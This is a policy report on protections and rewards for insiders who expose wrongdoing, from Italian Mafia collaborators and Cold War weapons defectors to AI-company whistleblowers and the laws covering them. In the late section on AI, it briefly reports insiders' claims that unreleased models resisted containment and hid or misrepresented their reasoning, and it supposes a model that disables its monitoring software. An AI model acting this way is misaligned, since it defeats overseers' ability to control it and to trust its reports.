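The Italian system's worst failure came in the investigation of Borsellino's murder. In 1992, the police arrested Vincenzo Scarantino, a petty criminal from Palermo whose brother-in-law belonged to the Mafia. In 1994, he falsely confessed to arranging the theft of the car that held the bomb. He named other men as accomplices, and the courts sentenced seven of them to life in prison.

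Almost none of Scarantino's story was true. He retracted it more than once, but the courts believed his confession over his retractions. In 2008 Gaspare Spatuzza, a genuine member of Cosa Nostra, told prosecutors that he had stolen the car, and they confirmed his account. The seven men left prison in 2011, some after well over a decade, and a court cleared them in 2017.

Italian courts may not convict anyone on an accomplice's word alone. This safeguard failed in Scarantino's case, partly because other prisoners lied to support his false story. Such corroboration is weak evidence when every witness wants something from the same prosecutors.

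In 2017 a court in Caltanissetta found that investigators had induced Scarantino to lie, so the promise of leniency alone does not explain his false story. The court called the affair one of the gravest deceptions in Italian judicial history. Three police officers later stood trial, but none was convicted, largely because too much time had passed. The authorities had been under enormous pressure to solve the case, and the program gave them something to offer a frightened man in return for the answer they wanted. The 2001 reform makes this kind of abuse somewhat harder because a collaborator can no longer keep adding names for years, but it does not help if the investigators themselves want the false story.

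We also can't tell from a single case, however terrible, how often collaborators lie. Courts have relied on testimony from hundreds of them, and most false statements that did no harm will never have become public.

### Complaints of broken promises

Many protected people say the state looked after them only as long as it needed their testimony. The strongest complaints are about leaving the program. A person might live and work for years under a cover name, then have to hand back the documents and resume the old name in the same town, with the same neighbors and employer. For a time, the commission normally refused to grant people leaving the program a permanent change of name, because it reasoned that they left only once the danger had eased. In 2023 it accepted that this policy exposed people to serious risk and began letting long-term users keep their cover names permanently.

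Money causes many of the other disputes. The commission used to withhold the lump sum from collaborators who owed money to the state, unless they put it toward the debt or agreed to a repayment plan. Some of the debts were court costs and charges for their own time in prison. In 2025 an administrative court ruled that the commission had no power to impose these conditions. The commission dropped them, but the tax authority can still seize the money before the collaborator receives it.

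That ruling shows the state's promises have some legal force. Protected people and former participants filed 74 appeals with the regional administrative court in 2024. The state won 76 percent of that year's rulings, including interim ones, and lost the rest.

Winning protection back in court does not always keep an insider safe. Lea Garofalo, who had grown up in an 'Ndrangheta family, told prosecutors about the crimes of her former partner's clan and entered the program in 2002. The commission withdrew her protection in 2006 because it thought her evidence added little. She won it back through the courts the following year but gave it up in 2009. That November, her former partner and his accomplices murdered her in Milan.

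Even people who stay safe often struggle to build a new life. Only 14 collaborators and 41 relatives found work in 2024. The service's psychologists report frequent anxiety and depression, especially in the first months away from home, and say that children suffer from being uprooted. Innocent witnesses who stay in their home areas can also struggle. The Italian Ministry of the Interior acknowledges that many of the business owners among them are in financial difficulty, in places where the Mafia still has a strong hold on the local economy.

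The ministry nonetheless rejects much of the public criticism. In 2022 it accused some protected people of giving the media a distorted picture, and in 2025 it argued that such complaints were few for a program of more than 3,000 people. The small number is not very reassuring, because people under protection can't speak freely. Since 2024 collaborators and witnesses have needed permission from the judicial authorities to give an interview, and prosecutors must clear the contents before publication. Anyone who breaks these rules can lose protection.

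## Insiders who exposed state violations and were resettled

Italy publishes a count of the people it protects. No government publishes a similar count of foreign officials, soldiers and scientists who exposed violations by their own state and then settled abroad, partly because secrecy helps keep them alive. The evidence consists of case histories, some told by the insiders themselves. These few cases can show whether an offer of safety existed when a particular person decided to leave, and how others checked what that person said, but not how many people such an offer would bring forward.

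| Insider | What he exposed | Promise of safety before he left | Wife and children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mordechai Vanunu, 1986 | Israel's nuclear weapons | None from any government | None |
| Vladimir Pasechnik, 1989 | Soviet biological weapons | None known | Joined him later |
| Ken Alibek, 1992 | Soviet biological weapons | Yes, after he asked | Left with him |
| Hussein Kamel, 1995 | Iraqi weapons programs | None known | Left and returned with him |
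| Grigory Rodchenkov, 2015 | Russian state doping | None from any government | Stayed in Russia |

### The Soviet biological weapons program

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop or produce such weapons. For two decades it was the only treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, according to CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland. The Soviet government then built a secret network of laboratories and factories under Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian drug maker.

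Pasechnik directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, where his staff worked on spreading germs from cruise missiles. In October 1989 he traveled to France on business and walked into the British embassy in Paris. His wife was waiting for him at the airport in Moscow. Nothing suggests that Britain had promised him anything.

The Times' obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), attributes his defection to conscience. He had tried to move his institute into medical research, but the authorities refused to let him test a possible cancer drug and used it to make plague more potent. Alibek, a former first deputy chief of Biopreparat, gives a less heroic account in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). He remembers a depressed man of 51 who faced compulsory retirement at 55 and wondered what he had accomplished. The accounts may both be true, but either way Pasechnik could defect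 only when his employer let him travel.

The British already suspected the program existed, but Pasechnik supplied the detail. Christopher Davis, an intelligence officer interviewed in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, helped question Pasechnik over several months and joined the first inspection of Soviet laboratories in January 1991. In a dark steel chamber built for explosions, the hosts said the light didn't work, and one of them seized the flashlight a colleague had handed to Davis. They blamed the dents in the door on workmen with a hammer. Davis thought some of the people he met had probably never heard of the Convention, and people who don't know about it can't report a breach of it, whatever a foreign government offers them.

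Pasechnik's information led first to diplomatic pressure and later to an admission. Soviet documents in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) record a joint American and British protest in May 1990. The foreign minister's notes for a meeting that August still contained a denial that the country had biological weapons. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of Russia, admitted the program existed in early 1992 and banned it that April. According to The Times, Alibek told his American contacts that Pasechnik's revelations had already pushed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to wind the program down.

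The result was still incomplete. British and American officials visited four Russian facilities in late 1993 and early 1994 under a September 1992 agreement, according to UK Parliament records. But Alibek wrote in 1999 that the Russian military had never opened its own biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

### Alibek and the offer he refused

Alibek's case is the best evidence here that the terms of an offer matter. In December 1991 he toured former American biological weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and concluded that the United States had given up such weapons. His superiors told the Kremlin the opposite, and he resigned. He went into business, but someone tapped his phone, and officials in his native Kazakhstan pressed him to return to weapons work. A friend in the KGB remarked that Alibek would never live abroad without his family and would never be allowed to leave with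 them.

During the American tour he had asked a Pentagon official, Lisa Bronson, whether someone with his experience could find a job in the United States, and she gave him her card. In 1992 he asked a businesswoman he knew to call the number, and she was told he would be welcome. When he visited New York that September, he learned he could work as a paid consultant on biological defense. The Americans wanted him to stay and let them bring out his family later, but he refused and flew back to Moscow. Within weeks he, his wife and their three children had left together.

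Alibek already wanted to leave when he received the offer, but it came before he took the greatest risk. He refused safety for himself alone and accepted once the offer covered all five of them. He also needed a telephone number, which he had only because his government had sent him to America. This is his own account, and he withholds the details of the escape to protect the people who helped.

Relocation didn't protect everyone close to him. His parents stayed in Kazakhstan. Investigators questioned nearly everyone he had worked with at Biopreparat, and some colleagues suffered for having known him.

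The Americans could check much of what Alibek told them against the account of Pasechnik, who had held a different position in the same organization. Alibek could also discuss weapon recipes with Bill Patrick, a veteran of the old American program. His claims about things he hadn't seen were weaker. He inferred from published Russian papers that scientists might be combining smallpox with Ebola, an idea that Peter Jahrling, an American army virologist, called "sheer fantasy." Alibek also earned his living from biological defense, so he stood to gain if officials took the threat seriously.

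Neither man could assume he was safe abroad. At a meeting in Moscow after Pasechnik disappeared, an official proposed killing him, and a KGB colonel cut the discussion short. According to the Lowy Institute's *Dead men walking*, former KGB general Oleg Kalugin wrote that assassinating defectors was established policy and that he knew of eight instances. Pasechnik died in Salisbury, England, in 2001, of a stroke according to his obituary. In 2018 attackers in the same city poisoned Sergei Skripal, a Russian officer who had spied for Britain, with a nerve agent. Pasechnik's son blames the Russian security services for his father's death, and The Jakarta Post's *UK poisonings leave Soviet defector's family in fear* (2018) quotes him as saying his relatives were "scared to death."

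### Rodchenkov and the Moscow laboratory

Grigory Rodchenkov ran the Moscow laboratory that tested Russian athletes for banned drugs, and he also helped them cheat, mixing steroids with alcohol for them to take. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, his staff passed samples at night through a hole in the laboratory wall to security officers, who opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles so that clean urine could replace the original.

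In November 2015 investigators for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accused Rodchenkov of destroying more than 1,400 samples. He lost his job and feared for his life. Within days he flew to Los Angeles with help from Bryan Fogel, an American filming a documentary about doping. Two former heads of Russia's anti-doping agency died the following February. In May 2016 Rodchenkov told his story to the New York Times. He later went into protection in the United States, while his wife and children remained in Russia.

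Like most of Italy's Mafia collaborators, he talked only after investigators had caught up with him. No government had offered him safety when he left, and other insiders could not have counted on a filmmaker's help.

Unusually, investigators could check much of his story in a laboratory. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor working for WADA, had experts examine stored bottles from Sochi. They found scratches inside the caps, salt levels that no human body could produce, and male DNA in samples from two female ice hockey players. McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes had taken part in the scheme or benefited from it.

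The laboratory's database provided a second check. An informant gave WADA a copy in 2017, and Russia handed over its own copy in 2019. Somebody had deleted hundreds of suspicious results from the Russian copy and planted messages suggesting that Rodchenkov had extorted money from athletes. WADA's work on the data led to penalties for more than 200 athletes.

Rodchenkov's evidence was stronger against the doping system than against individual athletes. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 Russian athletes whom the International Olympic Committee had punished over Sochi, because it found too little evidence against each of them, but it upheld findings against 11 others. Russian athletes competed at several Olympic Games without their flag and anthem, and in 2020 the US Congress passed a law named after Rodchenkov that makes it a crime to conspire to dope athletes at major international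 events.

### Hussein Kamel's return to Iraq

Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein, had run Iraq's weapons programs. In August 1995, after a feud within the ruling family, he fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives and children. King Hussein gave them asylum.

Iraq disclosed more about its biological weapons program before Kamel had told United Nations inspectors anything. The inspectors had already confronted the government with imports of far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals and laboratories could use, and it had admitted growing biological agents but had not admitted putting them into weapons. After Kamel left, the government expected him to reveal the rest, so it blamed him for the concealment, admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with these agents, and led the inspectors to a chicken farm stacked with boxes of documents. An insider who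 is senior enough may therefore force a disclosure just by leaving.

When the inspectors interviewed him on August 22, Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons on his orders after the 1991 Gulf War. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found that he had been broadly right. But before the invasion, American officials cited his defection mainly as proof that Iraq hid weapons from inspectors, and they left out his claim that the weapons had been destroyed.

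Jordan kept Kamel safe, but he had hoped to lead the opposition to Saddam, and Saddam's exiled opponents wanted nothing to do with him. In February 1996, after Saddam promised a pardon, Kamel and his brother took their families back to Iraq. Officials arranged for the wives to divorce them, and within days members of their clan stormed the house where they were staying and killed the brothers and several relatives.

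### Vanunu and the cost of checking first

Mordechai Vanunu had no effective protection. He worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear center at Dimona until 1985 and secretly took about 60 photographs there. In 1986 he gave them to the Sunday Times in London. Israel has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he exposed a state secret rather than a breach of that treaty.

The Sunday Times spent weeks checking Vanunu's story and asked a nuclear physicist, Frank Barnaby, to question him at length. During those weeks, an Israeli agent posing as an American tourist befriended Vanunu and persuaded him to fly with her to Rome, where her colleagues drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. The newspaper published the story a few days later, in October 1986. An Israeli court sentenced Vanunu to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

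Experts accepted that Vanunu's evidence was real, and many concluded that Israel had far more nuclear warheads than they had thought. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having any. After his release from prison in 2004, the government forbade him to leave the country and kept renewing the ban.

Like the newspaper, a government risks rewarding a liar if it moves an insider to safety before checking his story, but an honest insider is in most danger during the checking. Temporary protection would have dealt with both risks. Vanunu needed only a few weeks of it until his story was published, though he would have needed much longer to be safe.

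### Curveball

American officials gave an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany the code name Curveball. He landed in Munich in November 1999 with a tourist visa and told immigration officials he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. They sent him to a refugee center, where he joined a long line of Iraqis hoping to stay. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, he then abruptly changed his story and said he had led a team that equipped trucks to brew biological weapons.

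The German intelligence service questioned him and passed on its findings, but it wouldn't let the Americans interview him. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him by September 2001. A year later, mainly because of those reports, American intelligence agencies went from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to judging that it had them. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the trucks to the United Nations Security Council, and six weeks later the United States invaded Iraq. The trucks didn't exist, and the suspicious trailers that soldiers found were for making hydrogen.

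*The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) collects the findings of the official inquiries into this failure, which describe several checks that could have stopped Curveball. The most basic was to establish who he was. The only American who met him before the war wasn't sure he was who he claimed to be. The Defense Intelligence Agency saw its job as passing on his reports and left analysts to decide whether they were credible. The analysts found them credible largely because they matched what the analysts already believed about Iraq, a match that a competent liar would try to produce.

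The apparent corroboration was also poor. Three other informants had each supplied one report about mobile facilities. One was another asylum seeker, who later recanted. The CIA and a foreign service had judged a second to be a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a warning about him in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again two months later. Satellite pictures also showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trucks would have taken, but the analysts supposed that Iraq had built it to deceive them.

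Doubts inside the CIA either never reached its leaders or had no effect on them. Tyler Drumheller, who ran its European operations, says he warned the director and his deputy before Powell's speech. Both men deny having heard that the source might be a fabricator. The agency formally withdrew Curveball's reports in 2004.

Independent checks matter when informants can earn a visa, because false stories may outnumber true ones. Suppose five applicants at a refugee center know a real weapons secret and 100 would invent one to be allowed to stay. A check that passes 90 percent of true stories and 10 percent of false ones lets through an average of 4.5 true stories and 10 false ones, so only 31 percent of the stories that pass are true. A second check of the same quality raises this to 80 percent, but only if its errors are independent of the first check's. If analysts judge a story by whether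 it fits their expectations, a second review by analysts with the same expectations adds almost nothing.

Officials could check Pasechnik's account against Alibek's and against the buildings that inspectors entered. Rodchenkov's account led investigators to stored sample bottles that they could examine. Curveball's account had almost no support beyond his own word.

Residence may not have been his only motive. In 2011 he admitted to the Guardian that he had made up the trucks, and said he did it to bring down Saddam. That may be true, but it is also a more flattering explanation than wanting a German visa. Screening has to catch people who lie to gain residence as well as people who lie to harm the state they accuse, and a government already hostile to that state is especially easy to deceive.

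### Offers made in advance

None of the real insiders in these cases came forward in response to a published offer. A few governments have made such offers, but the results are hard to interpret.

During the Korean War, the United States promised asylum and $100,000 to the first pilot who delivered a Soviet-built MiG-15 fighter. American planes dropped more than a million leaflets advertising the offer in the spring of 1953, but no pilot delivered one before the fighting ended that July. In September a North Korean lieutenant, No Kum-sok, landed a MiG-15 near Seoul. He received the money but said he had never heard of the offer. He thought the promise of a good job and a home in North America would have appealed to pilots more than dollars, whose value they didn't know.

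South Korea has better data. It gives citizenship, housing help and settlement money to North Koreans who arrive, and it pays extra for secrets and military equipment. In March 2017 it raised the maximum payment for secrets from 250 million won to 1 billion won, then about $870,000. Arrivals fell from 1,418 in 2016 to 1,127 in 2017 and were about the same in 2018.

This is a poor test of the higher payment, because most arrivals are ordinary people from the provinces near China who have no secrets to offer. A 2005 cut to the money that everyone receives is more informative. South Korea reduced the basic cash payment for a single person from about 28 million won to 10 million, and moved some of the difference into bonuses for training and work. Arrivals fell from about 1,900 in 2004 to 1,400 in 2005, then rose to about 2,900 in 2009. If the payment had been the main attraction, arrivals should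 have stayed low.

Border controls seem to affect how many North Koreans reach South Korea far more than the payments do. Arrivals nearly halved in 2012, after Kim Jong Un took power and tightened controls, and fell to 63 in 2021, after North Korea closed its border because of the pandemic. The South Korean government counted about ten members of the elite, the most since 2017, among the 196 people who arrived in 2023. The payments had not changed, and much of the rise in elite arrivals probably came from diplomats and students already abroad who faced orders to go home as the border reopened.

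The US State Department's Rewards for Justice program, which dates from 1984, pays for information on terrorists and, more recently, on foreign hackers and evasion of sanctions on North Korea. It can also relocate informants and their families. The department says it has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people. In July 2003 it offered $15 million for each of Saddam Hussein's two elder sons, and within three weeks an informant led soldiers to both. But a $25 million reward for Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, produced nothing usable in almost ten years, and the CIA found him by tracing his courier. The department publishes its successes but not a yearly count of tips, so outsiders can't tell whether tips rise when it raises a reward. It is also much easier to check a fugitive's address than a claim about a secret laboratory.

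In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 allowed United Nations inspectors to take Iraqi experts and their families abroad for interviews, which is the closest thing to an advance offer of relocation for weapons scientists. No scientist left Iraq this way before the invasion. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, disliked the idea and said his team was not a defection agency. Scientists may also have feared for parents, brothers and cousins, whom the inspectors could hardly have moved as well.

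A simpler explanation for the scientists' silence is that Iraq had no stockpiles left for them to reveal. Many officials in Washington assumed that the scientists were too frightened to talk, and some surely were. But when nobody accepts an offer, that alone doesn't show whether insiders are afraid or have nothing to report.

### The insiders nobody hears about

These cases are a badly skewed sample because they include only people who got the information out, convinced someone and became publicly known. Officials who tried to leave and failed are mostly missing, as are those whom foreign embassies turned away as cranks. Successful cases can stay hidden too. The United States didn't announce Alibek's defection, and press reports in 1993 and 1994 mentioned a second defector without naming him. Even insiders who talk usually aren't resettled, because intelligence services often prefer that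 they stay in their jobs and keep supplying secrets.

Defection was rare. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* puts Biopreparat's staff at several thousand scientists and technicians, while Davis refers to tens of thousands of people over 25 years. Only two senior defectors from the agency are well known. Most of the others may have believed in the work or known only a small part of it, so we can't assume they would all have come forward if offered protection.

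The sample is least reliable for judging whether advance offers work. Suppose that in a program of 10,000 people, two would leave without any promise and another 50 would leave only if they had a credible promise of safety for their families. If no government makes that promise, historians will find only the two who left without it. Those two cases can't show that the promise doesn't matter, because the 50 people it would have moved stayed in the program.

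False claims are probably much more common than the known cases suggest because, as with Italy's collaborators, most lies that do no harm never become public. Curveball became famous because his story lasted for years and helped to justify a war.

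## What is known about AI insiders and their present options

Very few people could expose the most serious violations in AI. Karl Koch, who founded a Berlin nonprofit called the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) to support insiders at AI companies, estimates in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* that a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to the most advanced systems to notice the worst problems, such as a model that its developer can't control. Perhaps only dozens will ever have something that serious to report. These are guesses, and secrecy inside the companies may reduce the number who see the whole of a problem. One former OpenAI employee wrote that he often couldn't tell the person next to him what he was working on.

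With numbers this small, nobody could measure the effect of a reward or a new law the way Dey and colleagues did with thousands of lawsuits. If serious reports rose from five a year to ten, the increase could easily be due to chance.

Some of the best-informed people work outside the AI companies. Independent evaluators test new models for dangerous abilities, and contractors look for weaknesses, but a company can refuse them access in the future. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Koch, was an outside tester of OpenAI's GPT-4. He says he took his concerns about weak safety measures to the company's board and was removed from the testing program for doing so.

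### What surveys show

AIWI surveyed AI company staff anonymously in 2025. It sent a separate link for each company through its network and later invited any insider to respond. Koch reports that 55 percent of respondents didn't know of their company's whistleblowing policy, though the company said it had one. More than 90 percent couldn't name an organization that supports whistleblowers, and about half had little confidence that they could judge a risk. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that all respondents had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

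Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents, which matters even for a unanimous result. If 20 people chosen at random had answered, as many as one insider in seven could trust the government without any of them appearing in the sample. With 100 answers, that share would fall to about 3 percent.

The respondents weren't chosen at random, either. People in AIWI's network are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the survey may exaggerate distrust. But because a support organization ran the survey, they are also more likely to have heard of one, and other staff may know even less about where to get help.

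A second survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, should be more reliable. It covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI, and it screens out impostors with questions that only people in the industry should be able to answer. AIWI says it will publish a report.

Interviews with insiders suggest similar problems. In AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025), one employee who knew little about the company's procedures said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly." Another expected reporting to bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal. Five of the six companies that AIWI examined had not published their whistleblowing policies at the time.

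Among AI insiders, worry about safety is easier to find than trust in officials. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a US government-commissioned report that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. Legal protection wouldn't remove insiders' distrust of officials, and that distrust may explain why so many have gone to journalists.

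### What insiders stand to lose

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, which may be worth much more than their salaries. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff have no fixed term of employment and could miss out on large future payouts if dismissed. The article also criticized OpenAI for running its reporting channels through its legal team, which would have to defend the company against the same complaints. OpenAI revised its policy in January 2026 and put its compliance team in charge. The new policy followed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations at least in part, according to a news report quoted by AIWI.

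Foreign staff have more to lose because an employer can put their residence at risk by ending their job. AIWI's *Publications* identifies retaliation against non-citizens through their visas as a problem that existing whistleblower laws don't address. A worker in the United States on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled employees, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change status or leave.

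The industry is also small and concentrated around San Francisco. Ganz and Koch note in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a LawAI guest commentary, that couples there often both work in AI. One person's report can therefore threaten two careers.

Staying anonymous is harder at a company that can search its employees' messages. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes how OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team compared news stories containing leaked information with these records to find out which employees had seen that information.

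The fullest evidence on insiders' motives comes from other industries. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 to learn how to attract AI insiders. At least 26 of the 30 acted partly for moral reasons. Between 17 and 20 suffered retaliation, and at least four received death threats. At least 12 worried that no one would act on their report, almost as many as the 13 who feared retaliation.

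Beri and Baker took their cases from public lists, so they have no comparable data on people who stayed silent. The moral motives of people who spoke without much hope of payment or protection are weak evidence of what would persuade their colleagues to speak.

### Disclosures since 2024

In 2024 OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company and refused to sign an agreement never to criticize it. OpenAI had made keeping his vested shares conditional on signing. AIWI puts their value at about $2 million, or 85 percent of his family's net worth, while OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives $1.7 million. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. The law offered him little protection (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

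Kokotajlo spoke under his own name, with no promise of a reward. He was willing to give up most of his family's wealth, but his case can't show how many others would do the same. AIWI cites a claim that more than 500 former employees were bound by similar agreements. Many may have had nothing they wanted to say, but some probably kept quiet for the money.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the SEC about employment agreements that allegedly made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards. A reward was possible in this case, and the SEC has punished other companies for similar terms.

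Kokotajlo was also one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws cover illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared weren't illegal.

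Seven of the signers gave their names, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked for either company. The current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. This fits the idea that people speak more openly once they have less to lose, though 13 signers are too few to establish it. Signing brought no reward, and the letter itself gave the signers no legal protection.

Anonymous disclosures have become common since then. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists 16 about AI safety between March 2025 and February 2026, compared with six named disclosures over nearly a decade. The comparison exaggerates the trend because AIWI selected the cases, and a search for recent news stories will find more cases than a search for well-documented careers. In one of the anonymous disclosures, insiders said OpenAI had cut safety tests of its leading models from months to days.

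The insiders who gave their names have fared very differently. Three of the six founded organizations, and Shane Jones still works at Microsoft after warning about its image generator. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla and won two legal cases, but received only about £10,000 and remains unemployed.

The reason for a dismissal can remain uncertain even when the case is public. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation is itself a warning to everyone who still works there.

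The largest recent disclosure came in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people, who said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models were hard to contain or control in tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

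Mills doesn't name the sources, and some may not have worked for the two companies. They are not known to have suffered for speaking so far, and no reward was available. They described a general danger rather than a specific violation, so a regulator could do less with their account than with documents about one test.

The companies did not dismiss these worries. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Anthropic's head of alignment research had already written publicly that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Employees risk less by repeating what their leaders say than by accusing those leaders of lying, so this disclosure is a poor guide to how many would make such an accusation.

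### California's law

No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers in the United States, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Some laws cover particular industries, such as railroads, and some states have their own. The most important state law for AI is California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

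SB 53 requires the largest of these companies, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It also forbids them to make materially false statements about those risks. All companies covered by the law must report serious safety incidents. Employees who reasonably believe that their company has broken these rules are legally protected if they report it.

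A smaller group of employees, those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious safety incidents, can also report dangers that break no law. Ganz and Koch think this group probably includes most staff whose work relates to safety, but a court could define it more narrowly. The danger must involve a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also take one of a few forms, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

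Suppose a safety researcher finds that an unreleased model can disable the software that monitors it. The law covers risks from developing and using a model as well as releasing it, so the researcher could report this if the danger seemed large enough. But few people could say confidently whether such a flaw might kill 60 people or 40. A colleague in sales who saw the same test results might have no protection unless the company had broken a law.

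SB 53 protects reports to managers, California's attorney general and federal authorities, so it would not have protected an employee for talking to Axios. The law also requires the largest companies to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and inform their boards every quarter.

An insider who suffers retaliation can sue and ask the court to stop it immediately, and the employer bears the burden of proof. The state can fine the employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

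Contractors and outside evaluators are mostly unprotected. Ganz and Koch say legislators removed the evaluators from the bill at the last minute. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that AI companies had urged legislators to consider the harm of protecting people who might reveal trade secrets. That concern is legitimate, but weaker for a confidential report to the attorney general than for a leak to a newspaper.

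A protected report may still achieve little. Ganz and Koch note that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The attorney general's office has said it is hiring an AI expert, though.

### The European channel

The European Commission's AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI, including contractors and shareholders, can use it (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets the office ask them questions without learning who they are, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

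For its first eight months, the Commission's whistleblower tool came without legal protection from retaliation. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* reports that the Commission warned users of this at the launch and said the Whistleblower Directive would cover reports of breaches of the AI Act from August 2, 2026. AI insiders would then depend for protection on the same national laws and courts that have disappointed other European insiders.

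According to AIWI, the office invites reports on any activity that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, even if the activity doesn't violate the Act. But the promise of protection covers only reports of breaches, so an insider who reports a lawful danger would be wise to stay anonymous.

Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use the European tool if they don't trust their own officials to understand them. The office could investigate a model sold in Europe, but it could do little for an engineer in San Francisco whose employer fires her.

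### The federal bill and rewards

Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security. Covering reports of the second kind would solve the problem that the open letter described, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties.

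*AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, by Ronickher and Rothberg, emphasizes that the bill would also override nondisclosure, nondisparagement and arbitration agreements. An insider who suffered retaliation could get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) asks Congress to mention shares explicitly. For an employee who earns $300,000 a year and loses $2 million in shares, double pay for a year out of work comes to $600,000, so the case is worth fighting only if the court also compensates for the shares.

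Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, find that the bill meets most of their standards. But it might not protect evaluators whom companies hire to test their models, or employees who report violations of state AI laws. In a related guide, *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend protecting disclosures that are part of a person's job. This matters because safety researchers' job is to find dangers.

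The bill was still a proposal in August 2026. Congress was moving slowly on AI in general. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that three other AI bills had no date for a vote. If Congress doesn't pass Grassley's bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

| Option | Protection from retaliation | Dangers that break no law | Reward |
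|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for employees | Only for some staff, and above a high threshold | None |
| EU AI Office tool | Since August 2026, for breaches of the AI Act | Accepted, but without clear protection | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes, including contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | None |
| SEC program | Yes, for employees | No | 10–30% of sanctions |

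The SEC program is the only option in the table that pays insiders. It could cover a report that an AI company lied to investors about safety, and Anthropic now has public shareholders. Koch warns that an insider who speaks to the press first may lose the right to a reward.

Beri and Baker propose a reward program specifically for AI. It would pay whistleblowers a share of the sanction, perhaps a larger share than the SEC pays, because AI careers are lucrative. Money seems to have motivated eight of the 30 whistleblowers they studied, even though only four had used a legal process that could have paid them.

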